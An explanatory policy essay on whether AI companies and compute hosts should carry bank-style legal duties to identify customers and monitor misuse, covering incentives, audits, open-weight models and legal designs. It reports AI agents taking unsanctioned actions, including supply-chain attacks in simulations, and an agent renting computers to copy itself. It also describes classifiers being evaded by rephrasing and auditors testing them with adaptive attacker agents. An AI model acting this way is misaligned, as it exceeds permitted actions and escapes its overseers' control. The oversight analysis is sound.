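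Banks must verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government impose a similar duty on cloud hosts that rent out large amounts of computing power for AI. Once a customer's total computation passed a threshold, the host would have to verify the customer's identity, keep records, look for fraud and report any customer who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

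Hosts already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations, so they could apply the threshold without reading anyone's data. They could also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after allowing its export.

The US Commerce Department proposed bank-style checks for cloud companies in January 2024. James Lewis, a security expert, told Nover in *Banking rules are coming to AI* that China would eventually find a way around the checks, but that they would delay it by a few years.

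Egan and Heim's scheme covers companies that train advanced models. They explicitly exclude the computing that runs finished models for users, where the idea is harder to apply. Ansari points out that a training customer is typically large and easy to identify, while a host that serves finished models handles a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. A host learns something about the risk from knowing who rented 10,000 chips for three months, but very little from knowing who sent one request out of a billion, until somebody examines the request.

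Identity checks and content monitoring therefore belong with different companies.

| Company | What it can usually see | Duty that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the model | Requests, answers and agents' actions across many customers | Detecting misuse and cutting off access |
| Firm that builds a product on the model | Who its users are and what normal use looks like | Identifying users and acting on warnings |
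| Host that only rents out computers | Who pays and how much computing they use | Identifying large customers and keeping records |

When companies divide the work of monitoring, each may assume another is watching. US futures exchanges may hire a contractor for surveillance but remain responsible for the result. An AI law could copy this rule by making the company that runs the model answerable for every request, while letting it hire others to help. If Google's cloud serves Anthropic's model, the two companies would have to tell the regulator which of them is answerable. Google could still add its own checks, as it does when it screens for child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Claude.

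Anthropic already shares some of the monitoring work with customers who do not let it retain their data. In November 2026 it opened a public test of a system that helps these customers spot misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). This could close much of the monitoring gap that zero retention creates, except when the customer itself is misusing the model.

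### Would companies monitor enough anyway?

AI companies already do a lot of monitoring that no law requires. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that looks for suspicious activity, investigates it, tries to work out who is responsible and bans the accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its own safety policy, so it scaled up its tests of the model's safeguards. Companies also have selfish reasons to monitor, because misuse damages their reputation and can lead to lawsuits, as OpenAI has found since the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

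However, a company pays the full cost of its monitoring and suffers only part of the harm that monitoring prevents. Suppose a better classifier would cost $2 million a year and prevent $10 million in losses to hacking victims. If the company expects to bear 10% of those losses through lawsuits and lost business, the classifier saves it only $1 million, so it does not buy it. More generally, let *c* be the cost of an improvement, *H* the harm it prevents and *s* the share of that harm the company would bear. The company gains from the improvement only if

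*s* × *H* > *c*

whereas society gains whenever *H* > *c*. For hacking, *s* is probably small, because victims seldom find out which AI model the attacker used. Competition makes the problem worse if strict monitoring drives customers to a rival.

This is a good theoretical reason to expect too little monitoring, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Outsiders would need to know each company's coverage and recall to judge that. Evidence from older industries is mixed. US companies that voluntarily search for child abuse images differ enormously in how many they report. But TD Bank had a legal duty to monitor and still left most of its transactions unmonitored, which supports testing the monitoring more than it supports a duty alone.

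A legal duty could also weaken monitoring at the companies that do it best, because investigators who now look for new kinds of attack might spend their time producing records for inspectors. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard and letting each company choose its methods, though every audit still takes some staff time.

The case for requiring auditable monitoring is stronger for companies that do little monitoring now, since voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. Ansari rated 20 tools for governing AI use under four arrangements: national regulation, international agreements, industry self-regulation, and rules set by cloud platforms and marketplaces. Only one tool, letting outsiders see a model's written reasoning, was a central lever under self-regulation, compared with seven under national regulation and ten under platform rules. But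 Ansari's definition of self-regulation excludes independent auditors, so it doesn't cover the outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Voluntary governance that includes them might deserve a better rating.

### What outsiders can check

An auditor can compare billing records with classifier logs, plant fake misuse and re-examine closed alerts, but no set of planted cases can cover every way a user might disguise misuse of an AI. A bank payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and an exchange order has a price and a quantity. Language is open-ended, so a request for malware can look like homework, a security test or a scene from a novel, and a user can spread it over dozens of messages in several languages.

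Attackers can also adapt between audits. The Russian group's agents rewrote malware until security products no longer detected it, and an agent could likewise rephrase forbidden requests until a classifier let them through. The classifier's recall might fall from 90% in January to 60% by March, even if the classifier itself hadn't changed.

Auditors could respond by using their own adaptive attacker. They could give an AI agent a fixed budget, let it keep rewording its requests, and record how much it spends before it gets dangerous help. A system that costs $50 to get past is worse than one that costs $50,000, even if both catch 90% of a fixed set of planted cases. The result would still depend on the auditor's agent, so auditors would have to repeat the test as agents improved.

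An auditor must also know what counts as monitoring under the law. Ansari found that four large providers filter harmful content in different ways. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers have to call separately. Google lets customers choose how strictly to block several categories of harm, while Amazon sells a configurable filter. A law that required only "filtering" could lead an auditor to approve all four, however much they differed in what they caught.

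Commercial products already exist for 15 of Ansari's 20 tools. The least developed tools are mostly those that would let an outsider confirm what a company is doing without trusting its records, such as cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. For now, an audit can give good evidence about coverage, response times and known kinds of misuse if the company does not falsify its records. It cannot establish what share of all misuse the company catches.

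### Costs, and the move to open-weight models

The most serious objection to a monitoring duty concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, without any company reading their requests. If criminals respond to strict monitoring by switching to such models, the duty may reduce misuse of ChatGPT and Claude without reducing crime.

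How much this matters depends on how many people leave. Let *r*₀ be the share of misusers that companies stop today, *r*₁ the share of remaining misusers they would stop under a legal duty, and *d* the share who would switch to unmonitored models because of it. The duty stops more people than before if

(1 − *d*) × *r*₁ > *r*₀, or *d* < 1 − *r*₀/*r*₁

Suppose companies now stop 400 of every 1,000 misusers, and a legal duty would raise that rate from 40% to 70%. If 30% of misusers leave, companies stop 490 of the remaining 700, but if half leave, they stop only 350. In this example, the duty stops more people as long as fewer than about 43% leave.

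The formula ignores differences among misusers. Careful offenders are the most likely to leave, and monitoring would have missed many of them anyway, so their departure may not reduce detection much. But they may also be the most dangerous. Those who leave may have to use a weaker model, in which case the monitoring duty makes them less dangerous even though nobody catches them.

The size of this last effect depends on how far open models lag behind the best models. In AISI's 2025 tests of hacking ability, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, but cautions that we cannot predict from them whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models catch up within months, monitoring delays the misuse of each new ability without preventing it. A delay helps in computer security because software makers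 can use it to find and fix flaws first. It helps less against biological weapons because nobody can remove people's vulnerability to them in six months.

Monitoring may also slow the progress of open models by catching distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another, often better, model. Anthropic counts illicit distillation as misuse. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, it has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, of copying its models. If a company catches distillation early, the copy will be less capable. Cloud hosts could help too, since many people who want to run a large open model have to rent the hardware. Identity checks like those Egan and Heim proposed would at least let investigators find out who rented it, if the threshold were low enough to include such customers.

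The direct cost of monitoring is modest for a big company. The service in the earlier example, with 10 million conversations a day, needed 84 people to review each day's alerts. Covering seven days a week would take about 118 people, or roughly $12 million a year at $100,000 each. Engineers, auditors and wrongly suspended customers add to the cost. Monitoring also reduces privacy, and that loss has no agreed dollar value.

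Whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on which harms one counts. Suppose a legal duty cost companies and their users $2 billion a year. If it affected only ordinary fraud and hacking, it would have to prevent $2 billion of losses a year to break even. If it could also prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, it would break even by lowering the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to measure. People who think an AI-assisted catastrophe is quite likely will think the duty is worth the money. Those who think it is far-fetched will want evidence of reduced crime, which even the much older rules for banks have not produced. The fifth premise is therefore the least certain.

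### How well the comparison with banks holds

Ansari compares the monitoring of AI use with three older regimes and finds that none matches it exactly. Finance is the closest, because banks also check large numbers of small events on the state's behalf. Ansari draws three lessons from finance: that identity checks are feasible at scale, that regulators should be able to update reporting thresholds without a new statute, and that countries must cooperate to limit evasion. These lessons concern how to organise monitoring and don't show that it reduces crime, so a country that copied the banking regime might also copy its poor record on measuring results.

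The comparison with banks fits a user who misuses a model better than an agent that misbehaves by itself, because a bank's payment software does not launder money on its own initiative. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (break-ins through software or suppliers that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also published an incident report on an agent that took unsanctioned actions during a routine cyber test. When the agent is at fault, the company has to report on its own product, and it has more reason to play down the problem than a bank has to protect a customer.

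Drug safety is a better model for this case. Medicines can harm patients who use them as directed, and regulators in the United States and Europe run their own systems to collect reports of side effects. Doctors and patients can report directly, so the regulator does not depend on the manufacturer's honesty. A similar system for AI could take reports from businesses whose AI agents deleted files or broke into other computer systems. Like drug regulators, its staff would have to find a few severe cases among many trivial ones.

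Aviation also separates investigation from punishment. Independent bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents, while other agencies regulate the airlines. Ansari also recommends separating the reporting of incidents from liability for them. This would be hard to arrange for AI companies, which face lawsuits over dangers they noticed and did not report, and so may prefer not to record their near misses. The law could bar the use of near-miss reports in court while still letting victims sue over actual harm.

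Identity checks could also guard against a more extreme failure that Egan and Heim mention, in which an AI agent tries to rent computers to copy itself. If hosts had to confirm that every large customer was a legitimate legal entity, the agent would need a human accomplice or a convincing false identity.

AI companies also lack a shared reporting body like FinCEN. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", but nobody routinely receives reports from every AI company. A shared body could catch users who split a project among several models, but it would also gather sensitive conversations in one place.

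Ansari also rated how well each of the 20 tools works against different adversaries. The table gives the number of tools rated adequate.

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rated 17 of the 20 tools inadequate against a state that deploys AI itself, and the other 3 only partly effective. Such a state can run models on its own computers, where no outside company can filter, count or stop the requests. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, because a second rater checked only 7 of the tools, and only for how ready they were to use. Ansari also rated each tool separately, though several partial defences may work better together.

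Still, the finding about states is hard to dispute. It is a weak objection to a monitoring duty for commercial services, though, because US banking law doesn't control a hostile government's central bank either. Governments have to use other tools against such a state, such as export controls on chips. When a state's agents use a commercial service, the company has a chance to catch them, as Anthropic did with the Russian group, although it cannot know how many others it missed.

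### Which premises each kind of law needs

A legislature that doubts some of the premises can choose a weaker law.

| Design | What the company must do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Report serious misuse that it finds | Serious misuse occurs, companies sometimes notice it, and the authorities can use the reports |
| Capacity requirement | Maintain a working system for detecting and acting on misuse | Companies can also see much of the misuse, would otherwise monitor too little, and can monitor at a reasonable cost |
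| Capacity requirement with audit | Also let outsiders test the system | Outsiders can also tell a good system from a bad one |
| Licence | Satisfy a regulator before offering the service | The regulator can also judge the system before launch, and the danger justifies the delay |

A reporting duty is inexpensive and would still be workable if monitoring turned out to be impossible to audit. But it can reward companies for not monitoring, as the US rule on child abuse material does. It would work best if most large companies kept monitoring voluntarily and mainly needed a clear rule about when to tell the authorities.

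Requiring companies to be able to monitor their AI removes the reward for not looking for problems. But without an audit, a regulator may not learn that a monitoring system is broken until after a disaster or a leak. That leaves honest companies paying for good monitoring while others save money on systems that exist mainly on paper.

An audit makes sense even if outsiders can check only part of the monitoring. The law could require tests of coverage, response times and recall for a published list of harms, without any claim about total misuse. Companies might then neglect harms that aren't on the list, so auditors should be free to test for some of those without warning.

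A licence needs the most evidence, because the regulator has to decide before anyone has seen how the public uses the product. A mistaken refusal would keep a useful service off the market. Delays would also make open-weight models more attractive, since people can download them while the service waits for approval. A licence is easiest to justify for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe in its first week, because an audit a year later would be too late. It also becomes harder to enforce once a service has hundreds of millions of users, because withdrawing it would disrupt so many people, which is also why regulators seldom close large banks.

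### Limits by size and risk

A $12 million review team is a small expense for OpenAI but would bankrupt most startups. Exempting small companies that build on a large company's model therefore makes sense, because the large company can still monitor the requests. The dental software firm could be exempt from everything except identifying its users and responding to warnings.

The same exemption would be riskier for a small company that runs a powerful open-weight model on rented computers. Ten employees could serve a million users, and no larger company would be reading the requests. Exempting the company for its low revenue would create a legal, convenient and unmonitored service for people whom the big companies had banned. The duty for such companies should depend on what the model can do, with simpler paperwork for small firms and perhaps a shared monitoring service they could pay to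 use.

Legislatures often set thresholds by training computation rather than by what a model can do, because computation is easier to measure. But these thresholds go out of date quickly. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After three years, a law that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss equally capable models trained with about 4 × 10²⁴. A model can also do better on hard tasks if its operator lets it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess their threshold periodically for similar reasons. A regulator could instead set the threshold by test results, so that the law would cover any model able to break into a network like Zero Energy, however little computation its training took.
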